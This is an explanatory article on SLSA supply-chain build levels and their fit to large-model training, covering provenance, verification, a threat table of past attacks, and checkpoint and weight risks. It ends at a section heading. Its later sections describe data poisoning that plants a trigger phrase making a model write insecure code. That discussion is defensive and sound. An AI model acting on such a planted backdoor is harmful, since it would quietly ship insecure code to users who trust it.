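# SLSA Build Level Requirements and Their Application to Machine-Learning Training

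## What SLSA is and how it describes a build

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), is an industry specification for grading how far one can trust the record of how a piece of software was made. Software usually reaches users as a file produced by a build, a process that turns source code and other inputs into something a computer can install or run. Users cannot easily tell whether the file came from the published source code or whether an intruder altered it along the way. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders broke into the company's build platform and planted a program that added malicious code during each build, so a review of the source code would have found nothing. SLSA specifies what software producers and the operators of build services must do to give users reliable evidence of how a file was built. It does not assess code quality, and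 it offers little protection against a producer who deliberately writes malicious software.

A community of contributors maintains SLSA within the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a cross-industry body under the Linux Foundation. In October 2025 the project's steering committee had four members, who worked at Verizon, Google, Kusari and Datadog. Google's *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021) proposed SLSA publicly on 16 June 2021. The proposal drew on Google's years of experience with Binary Authorization for Borg, an internal system that allows only authorized programs to run on its production machines. This first version, 0.1, had a single scale of four levels, which mixed requirements for the source code (two people had to review every change) with requirements for the build. Google donated SLSA to OpenSSF the same year, and the first stable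 version appeared in 2023 (Google, 2023).

That version, 1.0, came out in April 2023. It divided the specification into tracks, each covering one part of the supply chain and having its own levels. The project published only the build track in that version and postponed the source requirements and the old top level. Version 1.1, released in April 2025, mainly clarified the text. Version 1.2, announced on 24 November 2025, brought source code back as a second track. At that point, SLSA contributors were still developing two more tracks, for build environments and for dependencies.

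The build track runs from Level 0, which requires nothing, to Level 3. Level 1 requires a record of the build, Level 2 requires a hosted build service that generates and signs the record, and Level 3 requires that service to resist tampering during the build.

### A build in four steps

In SLSA, an artifact is any immutable piece of data, such as a source file or a container image (a program packaged with what it needs to run). A file of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves, also fits this definition. An attestation is an authenticated statement about an artifact. The build track centres on an attestation called provenance, which identifies the platform, process and inputs that produced the artifact.

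The specification models a build as one of many independent executions on a shared platform. For example, a developer might release a new version of a small software library through GitHub Actions, a hosted service that runs builds for many customers.

First, the tenant, the user who defines the build steps, starts the build. The model treats every tenant as untrusted, even an honest developer, because anyone who steals the developer's password gains the same powers. The tenant supplies external parameters directly or through a trigger, such as the publication of a new version tag. For the library, these might be the address of a code repository and the identifier of one recorded state of the code. External parameters are literal values, and the code they point to is a dependency, meaning an artifact that the build fetches. An earlier version of the SLSA build model had a separate place for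 the "input source artifact", but the version 1.2 model has no formal notion of source. This makes it easier to apply to a process whose main input isn't code.

Second, the control plane prepares the build. The control plane is the part of the platform that starts each execution and produces its provenance. An administrator manages it, and the tenant must have no control over it. It interprets the external parameters, fetches the initial dependencies and sets up a build environment, such as a new virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others). Then it starts the execution.

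Third, the tenant's steps run inside that environment. These steps can be anything, such as compiling, testing, or downloading more packages from the internet. The platform keeps the environments of different builds apart, and the strength of that separation is one of the two properties that the levels measure.

In the fourth step, from Level 2 upward, the control plane issues provenance, a record that describes the whole process and identifies the output by its cryptographic digest, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The platform then normally adds a digital signature, which it computes from the record with a secret key and which anyone can check with the matching public key. The check fails if someone changes the record afterwards or signs a false one with a different key.

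Provenance helps only if someone checks it. A verifier, which may be a package registry or the user's own installation tool, checks the signature, compares the digest with the file, and compares the external parameters with the values expected for that package. The last comparison matters as much as the signature because an attacker who copies the library's repository, adds malicious code and builds it on the same service will receive authentic provenance with a valid signature. Only the unexpected repository address reveals the attack.

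### How much the platform and the environment include

SLSA defines a build platform as everything one must trust for the build to run faithfully, including the build service and its direct and indirect dependencies. The definition lists "software, hardware, people, and organizations". In the library example, the platform therefore includes GitHub's scheduling software, the physical servers, the company that operates them, and the employees with administrative access, who may be able to tamper with builds or the control plane.

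For large-model training, the definition covers the program that assigns jobs to machines, the storage that supplies the data, the network, the accelerators (chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do the training arithmetic) and every engineer with privileged access to any of these. SLSA's build model depends on separating untrusted tenants from trusted administrators, but in a company that trains its own models, the same engineer may write the training code and administer the machines.

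SLSA justifies this large and partly human base of trust with the principle "trust platforms, verify artifacts". Experts examine a small number of platforms by hand, which is slow and expensive, and software then checks each artifact automatically. The manual work therefore stays nearly constant however many artifacts a platform produces. This saves a great deal of work for a service that builds packages for thousands of projects. A cluster that spends two months on one model needs the same examination for far fewer artifacts, although each of them is worth far more.

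When a build is distributed over several computers, its build environment is the collection of all the machines, containers or virtual machines that run its steps. A training job on hundreds of machines therefore has a single build environment, and a requirement on that environment applies to every machine in it, including a replacement that joins halfway through.

### Training as a build

In October 2023, Google's security team proposed applying SLSA to machine learning. They wrote that a training process "can be thought of as a 'build'" because it transforms input data into output data. In this view, training data is a dependency and the trained model is the output. The team concluded, "We don't need special ML extensions for SLSA."

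Training a model qualifies as a build under SLSA, which defines a build as a process that transforms a set of input artifacts into a set of output artifacts and lets the tenant's steps be arbitrary. In practice, though, the team recommended existing build services for training that needs no GPUs or TPUs, and their experimental provenance tools were for smaller models. They also acknowledged that SLSA needed more work on how to describe datasets and pretrained models.

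Six months later, in the Google white paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) kept the analogy and listed ways in which it fits training poorly. Many organizations build ordinary software on a hosted system that follows predefined steps, and if a developer finds a mistake, a new build costs little. Training often consists of ad hoc steps that nobody records in a central configuration, and it may run across several systems. Because a run is expensive, many training libraries let people "sideload" new data or code into a running process, so inputs can enter in more ways than in a conventional build system. Chaudhuri and colleagues also reported that the higher build levels are particularly hard to reach for models, because training takes a long time, uses a great deal of hardware and is difficult to sandbox (confine to approved inputs and outputs).

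These reservations deserve weight because one of the paper's nine authors, Mark Lodato, also sits on SLSA's steering committee. But they are engineers' judgements, and the paper gives no measurements of how often training departs from its script. *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), also written for Google, repeated both the analogy and the difficulty a year and a half later.

An invented example shows how much the two kinds of build can differ. Suppose a company trains a language model for 60 days on 2,000 accelerators, eight in each of 250 machines. Hardware faults and maintenance interrupt the run 40 times, dividing it into 41 run segments that last about 35 hours on average. After each interruption, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the state of training. Staff also change the settings three times. On day 12 they lower the learning rate, which governs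 how far each training step moves the weights. On day 30 they change the proportion of data drawn from each source, and on day 47 they make the run save checkpoints more often. The machines stream the data, fetching it from storage as they need it and never holding a complete copy.

The table sets this 60-day run beside a package build that takes five minutes. The figures in both columns are illustrative.

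| | Five-minute package build | Invented 60-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 5 minutes | 60 days, or 86,400 minutes |
| Starts | One; after a failure the build begins again from nothing | 41: the first start and 40 restarts from checkpoints |
| Inputs | One recorded state of the code and the packages it needs | Code, settings, streamed data and, at each restart, a checkpoint |
| Human changes | None between start and finish | Three changes of settings |
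| Output size | A few megabytes | Hundreds of gigabytes of final weights, plus the checkpoints |

A long run is compatible with the four steps, since the build model sets no time limit. Streamed data also fits, at least in outline, because the tenant's steps may fetch dependencies while they run. Changes to settings are harder to fit, because the tenant specifies the external parameters when the build is invoked, and the new learning rate was not set until day 12. A provenance record that listed only the parameters from day 1 would describe the run inaccurately.

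The restarts make it unclear how many builds the 60-day run contains. If it is a single build, the control plane issues one provenance record at the end, which has to cover 41 starts, three interventions and an environment whose machines may have changed during the run. SLSA's build model fits better if each run segment is its own build. Each segment then takes a checkpoint as a dependency and outputs a later one, and any change that staff make at a restart is an ordinary external parameter of the next segment. The white paper gives this reading some support, since Chaudhuri and colleagues treat a checkpoint as a new artifact and recommend that developers record complete provenance for each one.

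A SLSA build level covers one build and does not indicate the level of its dependencies. Under the second reading, the final segment of the 60-day run could therefore reach Level 3 even if the checkpoint it started from came from a machine with no controls. To learn anything about the model as a whole, a verifier would have to follow the chain of checkpoints back through all 41 records.

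## What each build level requires

Version 1.2 divides the build track's requirements between the producer, which is the organization that owns and releases the software, and the build platform. The producer has three requirements, which stay the same from Level 1 to Level 3. The platform has five, which accumulate as the level rises, so a producer moves up mainly by switching to a platform that meets more of them. SLSA's *Producing artifacts* gives the level at which each requirement begins, where "build service" is an older name for "hosted".

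| Responsible party | Requirement | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | Choose a platform capable of the level | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Producer | Follow a consistent build process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Producer | Distribute the provenance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform | Provenance exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Platform | Provenance is authentic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Platform | Provenance is unforgeable | No | No | Yes |
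| Platform | Builds are hosted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Platform | Builds are isolated | No | No | Yes |

SLSA's *Build* overview explains what each level is for. Level 0 has no requirements and suits test builds that a developer makes and runs on the same machine. Level 1 catches mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version of the code, but anyone can forge its provenance. Forging provenance at Level 2 takes a deliberate attack. The attack may be easy, but requiring it deters employees who would lose their jobs over it. At Level 3, forgery requires exploiting a vulnerability, which is beyond the ability of most adversaries. SLSA recommends Level 3 for most software releases and warns that existing platforms usually need significant changes to reach it.

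The requirements use "must", "should" and "may" in the strict sense common to internet standards. A platform that breaks a "must" does not conform, a "should" allows exceptions for good reason, and a "may" is optional. The operator of every platform must follow industry security practice, including access control, prompt updates and careful handling of cryptographic keys. SLSA leaves the exact definition of a secure platform to other standards.

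Version 1.2 changed none of this, and the release announcement by SLSA (2025) describes it as backwards compatible with version 1.1.

### The producer's duties

To reach Level 3, the developer of the small library described earlier must choose a build platform that can issue Level 3 provenance and apply any controls that the platform requires its users to set. Version 0.1 of SLSA had further requirements for producers that affected how they could build a package, but version 1.0 removed them.

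The producer must also build consistently enough for verifiers to form expectations about the build process, which is SLSA's only test of consistency. Some package ecosystems require a configuration file naming the source repository and build parameters, which the producer must keep up to date. In others, verifiers expect later releases to be built the same way as the first.

A training team could fail Level 1 by not following a consistent build process, whatever it does about signatures or isolation. The ad hoc steps that Chaudhuri and colleagues described give a verifier no basis for predicting how a run should be carried out. A team that starts every run through the same launch program, with the settings in a version-controlled file, would probably meet the requirement even if the settings differ a great deal between runs.

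Finally, the producer must distribute the provenance to the artifact's users or arrange for a package registry to do so. This is awkward for a company that keeps its training methods secret. For closed-source software, SLSA suggests a verification summary attestation, in which a third party or another verifier the consumer trusts states that it checked the provenance against a policy and found that the artifact met a certain level. The consumer relies on the verifier's judgement without seeing the details. However, the clause on the producer's duty mentions only provenance, so it is unclear whether a summary alone fulfils it.

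### How the demands on provenance tighten

SLSA measures the completeness, authenticity and accuracy of provenance. Completeness concerns what information the provenance record contains. Authenticity is how strongly the record is tied to the platform that issued it, and accuracy is how well it resists tampering from within the build.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Best effort; a few fields may be absent if they are prohibitively expensive | Should be complete, but may miss some external parameters | Must list every external parameter |
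| Authenticity | No requirement | Consumers must be able to confirm who issued the record and that nobody has altered it | Same as Level 2 |
| Accuracy | No requirement | The control plane generates the record, with some protection against tenants | Strong resistance to forgery by tenants; signing key out of reach of the build steps |

Level 1 requires a provenance record that identifies the output by its cryptographic digest and describes how the platform produced it. The platform must generate this record automatically, so a training log that an engineer writes by hand does not count. The record needs no signature, and the platform can be an individual's workstation. A researcher who adapts a small model on a desktop could reach Level 1 with a tool that writes the provenance when training ends.

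Level 2 adds the requirement that people can confirm the provenance record is authentic, normally by checking a digital signature, although other methods are acceptable. SLSA recommends signing methods that help people detect a stolen key, for example by entering each signature in a transparency log, a public list that allows entries to be added but not removed. The control plane must generate the record from data it obtains from the platform itself. It also needs some security control that prevents tenants from tampering with the record, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for that control. SignPath, a code-signing company, promises in its documentation that nobody can tamper with the contents of its Level 2 provenance, which is more than Level 2 requires.

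A platform can also meet Level 2 by repeating the build afterwards and issuing provenance if the result matches bit for bit. Repeating a five-minute package build takes another five minutes. Repeating the hypothetical 60-day run on 2,000 accelerators would take another 120,000 accelerator-days, and the second run might not produce identical weights. In practice, a platform that trains a large model has to generate the provenance during the original run.

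Level 3 requires no additional fields but makes the existing ones harder to falsify. The control plane must generate or verify each field and keep the signing key out of the environment where the tenant's steps run. Level 3 also requires the provenance to fully capture external parameters, which Level 2 does not. For example, if staff lower the learning rate on day 12 by sending a new value to the running job, a Level 2 record may omit the change.

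### What a tenant may supply, and what may be missing

Both Level 2 and Level 3 let the tenant supply the names and digests of the output files. The digest ties the record to the file, but an attacker gains nothing by building from her own repository and reporting the digest of the genuine library as her output. The control plane signs a record that falsely attributes the genuine file to her build, but a verifier will reject the record because the repository address is wrong, and the file with that digest is still the harmless one. SLSA adds that her claim could even have been true, since any build can "produce" a file by copying it from input to output.

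The exception is convenient for training because the job can compute the digest of several hundred gigabytes of weights as it writes them, so the control plane does not have to read the files again. However, the argument that the exception is safe covers only builds with unexpected parameters. If an intruder takes over a run whose parameters are all correct, the intruder can report the digest of any file, and the record will pass every check. Build isolation has to protect against that case.

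At Level 2, the tenant may also supply any field that the level does not require, such as the list of resolved dependencies (the artifacts the build fetched). The platform should document which fields these are. The wording for Level 3 is less clear. One sentence requires the control plane to generate or verify every field, but the next prohibits the build steps from altering the record "except as noted" under Level 2. On a strict reading, the control plane must check any dependencies the tenant lists, but on a looser one it may pass the list through unchecked.

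No build level requires the provenance to list every resolved dependency, and completeness is "best effort" even at Level 3. According to SLSA, the trusted control plane writes the provenance, which makes the record more trustworthy but, in practice, less detailed. A control plane outside the build environment cannot easily detect everything that the steps inside download.

This leniency matters more in training than in packaging. A package's provenance may omit a testing tool or a small library, but the provenance of the 60-day run may omit an entire dataset that the machines streamed, even though the data largely determines how the finished model behaves. The model could still be at Level 3, so a consumer who wants to know what data went into it needs a fuller record than any build level guarantees.

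### Hosted and isolated builds

From Level 2, every build step must run on a hosted platform, not on an individual's workstation. The platform can use "shared or dedicated infrastructure", so a company's own training cluster can qualify. SLSA's examples are GitHub Actions, Google Cloud Build and Travis CI, which are all services that one company runs for many others, but the clause does not require an outside operator.

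Level 3 adds isolation: the platform must keep the build free of outside influence that the build did not itself request. The platform has to guarantee that:

- no build can reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance;
- builds that overlap in time cannot influence one another;
- each build gets a fresh environment, which no earlier build could have altered;
- no build can plant false entries in a cache (a store of reusable files) that another build uses;
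- the platform opens no service that allows remote influence, unless the provenance records all such interactions as external parameters.

These guarantees apply between builds of the same project as well as between builds of different projects. If a team trains a large model on part of a cluster and runs small experiments on the rest as separate builds, the platform must isolate the experiments from the main run, even though the same team started them.

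### What Level 3 leaves to the producer

The platform is responsible for all five guarantees. SLSA places "no sub-requirements on the build itself" and limits Level 3 to ensuring that a well-intentioned build runs securely. The platform does not have to stop a producer from running a risky build. For example, a training script that downloads unreviewed text from the open internet can run at Level 3 if the platform meets its own requirements.

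Level 3 sets no time limit on builds. SLSA's guidance for assessing platforms includes the question of how long a compromised environment could remain active, but this is a prompt for discussion, and no particular answer automatically fails a platform. Start and finish times are optional in the provenance, so a verifier may not be able to tell from it how long a build lasted.

Level 3 requires builds to be isolated but does not forbid network access. SLSA reserves hermetic builds, which roughly means builds that run without a network, for a possible future level. A training run can therefore stream its data from storage, because the training code itself requests the data. If an engineer pushes new data into the running job from outside, the Level 3 provenance would have to record it as an external parameter, because the build did not request it.

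The build track in SLSA version 1.2 has no separate requirements for scripted, "parameterless" or hermetic builds. The alpha version, 0.1, required scripted builds at all four levels and parameterless and hermetic builds at the top one. Of the scripted-build requirement, version 1.2 keeps only the rules that the producer follow a consistent build process and that provenance be generated automatically. Many people think the build requirements are stricter than this, and the alpha version may be partly responsible. The services that SLSA names as examples probably reinforce that impression, since their customers mostly use them for short, scripted jobs that run without supervision. A long training run can depart from these habits without violating any SLSA requirement.

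Each build requires a fresh environment, so the operator must provide one for the 60-day run if it counts as a single build, or 41 if it counts as 41 builds. The wording permits both readings, but they give very different protection against an intruder who gets into a machine during the first week.

### How a verifier uses a level

An artifact's provenance identifies the builder but does not have to state a build level. The verifier looks up the level it is prepared to grant that builder. Kooi (2023) explained in the conference talk *SLSA Conformance* that many platform requirements are impractical to record in an artifact's provenance, so consumers have to decide for themselves whether a platform conforms. They can rely on the operator's published answers to SLSA's assessment questions or on a certificate from an outside auditor.

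The verifier draws up a table of trusted builders once, before it examines any artifact. Each row pairs a signing key and a builder's identifier with the highest level the verifier will accept from them. The verifier accepts a key only for the builder it is listed with, so it would reject a Google Cloud Build build signed with GitHub's key. It may also assign a platform a lower level than the platform's operator claims, such as Level 2 instead of Level 3. If a platform has several modes with different security, each mode must have its own identifier. A training cluster with a normal mode and a less secure debugging mode would need two rows in the table.

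For each artifact, SLSA then recommends these checks:

1. Check the signature on the provenance against the keys in the table.
2. Compute the digest of the file and compare it with the digest in the provenance.
3. Confirm that the record is in the SLSA provenance format, and look up the builder's level. A builder that is missing from the table gets Level 1.
4. Compare the build type (the template that defines how to interpret the parameters) and the external parameters with the values expected for that package, and reject any parameter that the verifier does not recognize.

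The verifier can then do the same for any dependencies listed in the provenance, but this step is optional.

Steps 1 to 3 apply to a model without difficulty, apart from the time needed to compute a digest of very large files. Step 4 is harder because someone has to know the expected values in advance. SLSA offers three ways to form these expectations. The verifier can accept the first version of a package and raise an alert when a later one differs. The producer can announce the expected values through an authenticated channel. Or the values can be defined in the source repository, so that the verifier only has to know which repository belongs to the package.

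Trusting the first version works for a library with a new release every month. It is weak for a large model, which may have no earlier version made in the same way. The verifier would then accept the most valuable artifact with nothing to compare it against. Announced values are more useful, but a training run can have hundreds of settings. SLSA permits a range of values for a parameter if every value in the range is known to be safe. An engineer might be able to give such a range for how often the run saves a checkpoint, but it is much harder to say which mixtures of training data are safe.

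SLSA's guidance for verifiers suggests a way around much of this. If a verifier struggles to form meaningful expectations, the parameters may be too detailed, and the producer should move them into a configuration file in the source repository. The provenance then needs only the repository as a parameter, and the repository's address stays the same from build to build. For the 60-day run, the learning rate and data mixture would be in a version-controlled file. Staff would commit each change as a new revision, and the next run segment would read it when it starts. This makes the verifier's task manageable, but checking the settings is left to whoever reviews changes to the file, and the build track has no requirements for such reviews.

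## Which attacks the build levels stop and which they leave open

The build track defends against an adversary who wants to put unofficial behaviour into a package without anyone noticing. In SLSA's formal definition, a build with external parameters P would produce a file with digest X, and a build with different parameters P′ would produce a file with digest Y. The adversary wants provenance that lists P as the parameters for the file with digest Y.

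For the small library, P is the official repository and a release tag, and X is the genuine library. P′ is the attacker's copy of the repository with a backdoor added, and Y is the library with the backdoor. Accurate provenance for Y names P′, so a verifier rejects Y. To get around this, the attacker can start a build from the official repository and replace a source file while it runs, so that the control plane records P but the build produces Y. Isolation at Level 3 guards against this. She can also build from her own copy and then edit the provenance to name the official repository. The signature at Level 2 guards against that edit.

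For a model, P might be the approved data mixture and X the resulting weights. P′ is the same mixture plus documents that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and Y is the weights with that hidden behaviour. Adding such documents is called data poisoning. The attacker can swap data files during an approved run, or train on the poisoned mixture and falsify the record.

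The formula fits training less well than software. It assumes that P produces only X, but a repeated run may produce different weights, so a verifier could not determine by retraining whether it had X or Y. P also refers to the mixture without containing it. If P is a storage address and an attacker edits the files there, P now produces Y. The attacker doesn't need to forge the provenance, because it can accurately record that Y came from P.

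### The threats, letter by letter

SLSA version 1.2 labels threats from A to I by where they arise in the supply chain, and treats dependencies separately. The build levels mainly address threats D to G. The source track covers the writing, reviewing and management of source code.

| Threat | Known case | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | SpySheriff, malicious software sold as protection against spyware | Nothing in SLSA |
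| B. Modifying the source | SushiSwap, where a contractor added code that redirected cryptocurrency to himself or herself | Two-person review, at Source Level 4 |
| C. Source code management | PHP, where an intruder broke into the project's code server and added two malicious changes | No build level; the source track helps in part |
| D. External build parameters | The Great Suspender, published from something other than its stated source | Build Level 1 and a comparison with expected values |
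| E. Build process | SolarWinds | Build Level 2 in part, Level 3 for most of it |
| F. Artifact publication | Codecov | Build Level 1, or Level 2 if the attacker also alters the provenance |
| G. Distribution channel | A researcher's mirrors of several package registries | As for F, if the consumer verifies |
| H. Package selection | A malicious package with a name like Browserify's | Mostly nothing in SLSA |
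| I. Usage | Default passwords left unchanged | Nothing in SLSA |
| Dependencies | event-stream | No build level; SLSA applied to each dependency |

Building from the wrong source is the simplest attack for a verifier to detect. The attacker may use an unofficial copy of the repository, an experimental branch or an unexpected setting, and SLSA gives the example of a compiler flag that changes the meaning of the code. A verifier can detect all of these from Level 1 provenance, as long as nobody has falsified it. The attacker could instead edit the verifier's list of expected values so that the malicious build is accepted, so SLSA calls for some form of authorization, such as two-party review, for changes to that list.

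The SolarWinds intruders tampered with the build. According to Krebs on Security (2021), an update SolarWinds released in October 2019 already contained their test code. By February 2020 they were adding a backdoor to Orion, the company's network management product, and SolarWinds signed and distributed the result as a normal update. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked on the investigation, describes the method. Malware on the build server checked every second whether the build program was running. When it found an Orion build, it replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to end and restored the original. It compared digests before the swap, probably because a mismatched file could have broken the build and alerted developers. A scheduled task restarted the malware whenever the machine booted.

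The official source code was P, and the file customers installed was Y. The company's signature was genuine, but it showed only who released the file.

It is less certain that Level 3 would have prevented the SolarWinds attack. SLSA claims only that the higher levels make it harder for attackers to forge provenance and remain on the platform. A fresh environment removes malware left by an earlier build, but it doesn't help if intruders control the system that creates the environments, because they can infect each new one. *Solarwinds, the gift that keeps giving* reports that SolarWinds already created virtual machines for its builds and deleted them afterwards, and that a leftover machine held the malware. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, fresh environments alone were not enough.

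The attacker who compromised Codecov did not need to tamper with a build. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that the attacker found a storage key in one of the company's public container images and used it to alter a script that customers downloaded and ran in their own builds. The altered script collected environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, dates the alteration from 31 January 2021 and its discovery to 1 April. A customer found it by comparing the script's digest with the one on GitHub, a check that Codecov acknowledged it had not properly documented.

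Level 1 provenance would have exposed the altered script in the same way, because the digests would not have matched. But an attacker who can overwrite the script can also overwrite an unsigned record stored beside it. Customers need Level 2's signed provenance to guard against such an attacker.

Provenance stops an attack only if someone checks for it. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a hijacked account on npm, the main JavaScript package registry, to publish malicious versions of axios, a library that 174,000 other packages depend on. Datadog Security Labs reports that the attacker published directly from the account, bypassing the project's build service, and that npm removed the versions after about three hours. The previous genuine release had come through GitHub Actions. The malicious versions had no provenance, according to VentureBeat (2026), and npm had no rule that rejected them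 for lacking it.

A mirror is a server that offers copies of a registry's packages, so whoever runs it can substitute other files. The checks are the same as for Codecov, but the consumer has to make them because the registry checks the file before it reaches the mirror. If a company distributes only a verification summary with its model, an attacker could replace both with a different model and that model's genuine summary. The signature would be valid, so the consumer must also confirm that the summary names the model they requested.

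### Contributors, maintainers and administrators

SLSA asks consumers to judge a platform against three adversaries, each with all the powers of the one before.

A project contributor can start her own builds, choose their parameters and run any code inside them. She can read and copy the official repository but cannot change it. The library attacker fits this profile. Checking Level 3 provenance against expected values stops her unless she finds a serious vulnerability in the platform.

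A project maintainer can change the official repository, alter the build's configuration and start builds under the project's name. If she adds a backdoor to the official code, she doesn't need to forge the provenance, because it will be accurate and will name the expected repository. Level 3 makes secret tampering harder. If the platform lets her log into a running build and alter it, the provenance must list her actions as external parameters, and the verifier will reject the unexpected values. She therefore has to leave her change in the repository, where a reviewer might find it. SLSA lists the threat of altering a running build under "Build L2+", although only Level 3 requires a complete list of external parameters.

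The blog Adventures in Nodeland raised a similar objection after the axios attack, arguing that provenance would have made the hijacked maintainer appear trustworthy. The post implies that axios did not use npm's system for publishing from a build service, but Datadog Security Labs found from registry metadata that it did. The objection still holds when an attacker uses the official release process. The axios attacker bypassed that process, and the missing provenance was a visible warning.

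SLSA excludes malicious insiders at the build platform from the threats Level 3 covers, because Level 3 separates tenants from the control plane and a platform administrator already has access to the control plane. An administrator can run any code on the platform, change network traffic, log into build environments and access the control plane's secrets. An administrator can therefore alter a build in progress, or use the real key to sign a statement that P produced Y, and the verifier's checks will all succeed. Consumers have to decide whether the operator's controls, such as two-person approval and audit logs, justify trusting the operator. A working draft of SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* assigns this threat to the second level of the proposed build environment track.

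This exclusion is easy to miss because SLSA lists protection against "insider threats" among the benefits of Level 3. That protection covers insiders at the producer, but not an engineer who also administers the cluster, as may happen in a company that trains its own models.

### What SLSA leaves out

SpySheriff could have had accurate Level 3 provenance and still been malicious. SLSA leaves users to decide whether to trust the producer, for instance by whether many people read its source code or whether it has a legal reputation to lose. Bad source code can also get through, since even the source track doesn't address two colluding reviewers, or a reviewer who approves a change without reading it.

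An artifact's level also does not cover its dependencies, because build levels are not transitive. In the event-stream attack, someone who controlled a minor dependency published a malicious version that did not match its source code. Packages that used it could have reached Level 3 with the malicious code inside.

SLSA does not require an artifact's dependencies to meet the artifact's own level, because that would make the levels impractical to reach. If Level 3 required every dependency to be at Level 3, no producer could reach it until everything earlier in the supply chain had, starting with the compiler that built the compiler. Those distant components are also the least risky. Separate levels let each producer start with whatever matters most, which SLSA describes as a lesson from deploying other security controls at Google. A consumer can still check the dependencies one by one, which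 would have exposed the event-stream package, but only if the provenance lists them. The SLSA draft proposes a separate dependency track and a Level 4 that would require a complete list.

The same reasoning applies to training. A rule requiring every input to be at Level 3 would exclude any model trained on ordinary web pages, because those pages have no provenance.

SLSA also leaves name confusion open, because verifiers tie their expectations to a package's name. If a user downloads a model whose name differs by one letter from the intended one, its provenance may still be valid for the name the user typed. SLSA can stop a related attack, in which someone registers a company's internal package name on a public registry. A company that builds its internal packages at Level 2 or above and checks their provenance at installation will reject the attacker's package.

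### Poisoned data, swapped checkpoints and stolen weights

Provenance can reveal poisoned data if someone launches the 60-day run with an unapproved dataset, because the parameters then differ from the expected ones and a verifier can reject the model. It doesn't reveal poison that was already in the approved mixture, such as text an attacker planted on public websites before the company collected it. In that case the company trained on exactly the data it declared, so P is correct, the provenance is true, and every check passes at Level 3 as well as at Level 1.

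Checking a dataset's provenance doesn't rule out poisoned data. Collecting the pages is a build in SLSA's sense, and a Level 3 record could show which program ran and with which list of addresses. The record goes back no further than the pages, which strangers wrote and could change. Two people can review every change to a few thousand hand-written training examples, as Source Level 4 requires for source code, but they cannot read billions of documents. Finding poison in a collection that large takes other methods, such as filtering the data and testing the model's behaviour.

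An attacker might also edit the files after the company has approved them. If the parameters contain only a storage address, a verifier checking the parameters won't detect the edit. Although no build level requires it, the company can guard against this by listing the files and their digests, putting the digest of that list in the parameters, and having the training program refuse any file that doesn't match the list.

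A swapped checkpoint is easier to detect because there can be a trustworthy earlier record to compare it with. Suppose the run stops on day 30 and an intruder replaces the latest checkpoint in storage before the run restarts. If each run segment is a separate build, the provenance of the segment that just ended contains the digest of the checkpoint it saved. The next segment can compute the digest of the file it is about to load and stop if the two differ. If the company compares the records only after day 60, it will still find the swap, provided the later record includes the digest of the checkpoint that was loaded. By then it will have trained from the wrong weights for 30 days on 2,000 accelerators, or 60,000 accelerator-days.

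If the whole training run counts as one build, the checkpoints are internal files and the provenance need not mention them. It would list the approved parameters and the digest of the finished weights, so a verifier would see no sign that a checkpoint had been swapped. Replacing the finished weights after training resembles the Codecov attack, and a verifier can detect it using the digest in the signed provenance, whether or not the whole run counts as one build.

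The build levels don't measure protection against theft of the weights. SLSA focuses on integrity, meaning protection against unauthorized changes, with availability as a secondary concern. Copying the weights does not change them, and the copy has the same digest as the original, so the original provenance remains valid for it. Level 3 protects the platform's own secrets, and SLSA's questions for assessing a platform include how it stops one build from reading another's files. A platform that does well on these questions may be harder to steal from, but making the finished weights publicly downloadable would not change its build level.

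## Why hermetic and reproducible builds were dropped from the requirements

Provenance for a Level 3 build may omit a whole dataset, and a platform administrator can falsify it without a verifier noticing. SLSA's alpha version, 0.1, addressed both problems at a fourth level, which version 1.0 left out. That level's requirements for hermetic and reproducible builds would have constrained model training more than any requirement in the current build track does.

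SLSA version 0.1 had a single scale of levels. Level 1 required a scripted build with provenance, which could be unsigned. Level 2 added version control and a hosted build service that authenticated the provenance. Level 3 set security standards for the source and build platforms, and the contributors imagined that auditors would certify platforms against them. Level 4, "the ideal end state", combined two-person code review with the strictest build requirements. It also required administrators to get a second administrator's approval before overriding any of the guarantees.

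SLSA's *Requirements* for version 0.1 contained eight requirements for the build process.

| Requirement in version 0.1 | Levels | Meaning | Fate in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted build | 1–4 | A script defines every step, and the only manual command starts it | Removed as redundant |
| Build service | 2–4 | No step runs on a developer's workstation | Kept at Level 2 as "hosted" |
| Build as code | 3–4 | The build's definition comes from text files under version control | Removed as redundant |
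| Ephemeral environment | 3–4 | Each build gets a new environment | Merged into isolation at Level 3 |
| Isolated | 3–4 | Other builds cannot influence this one | Kept at Level 3 |
| Parameterless | 4 | The user chooses only the source location and the entry point | Left out with Level 4 |
| Hermetic | 4 | The build declares all inputs in advance and runs without a network | Deferred with Level 4 |
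| Reproducible | 4, unless justified | Repeating the build gives an identical output | Deferred with Level 4 |

### What the two requirements demanded

A hermetic build had to declare every source, build step and other dependency before it started. Each had to be declared with an immutable reference, which always points to the same artifact, such as a storage address combined with a digest. The control plane then had to fetch and check the artifacts and run the build steps without network access. Since nothing undeclared could enter the build, the provenance would list every dependency. However, the ban on network access was only "best effort". SLSA accepted an ordinary container with no network connection, even though a determined adversary might escape it.

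The requirement for reproducible builds was weaker than its name suggests, because a producer who could not meet it could give a justification instead. One acceptable justification was profile-guided optimization, in which a compiler tunes a program using measurements from running it. The build service could pass on a producer's claim of reproducibility without testing it, and nobody had to repeat the build. A training team could probably have complied by explaining that its arithmetic varies from run to run.

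### Documented reasons and likely ones

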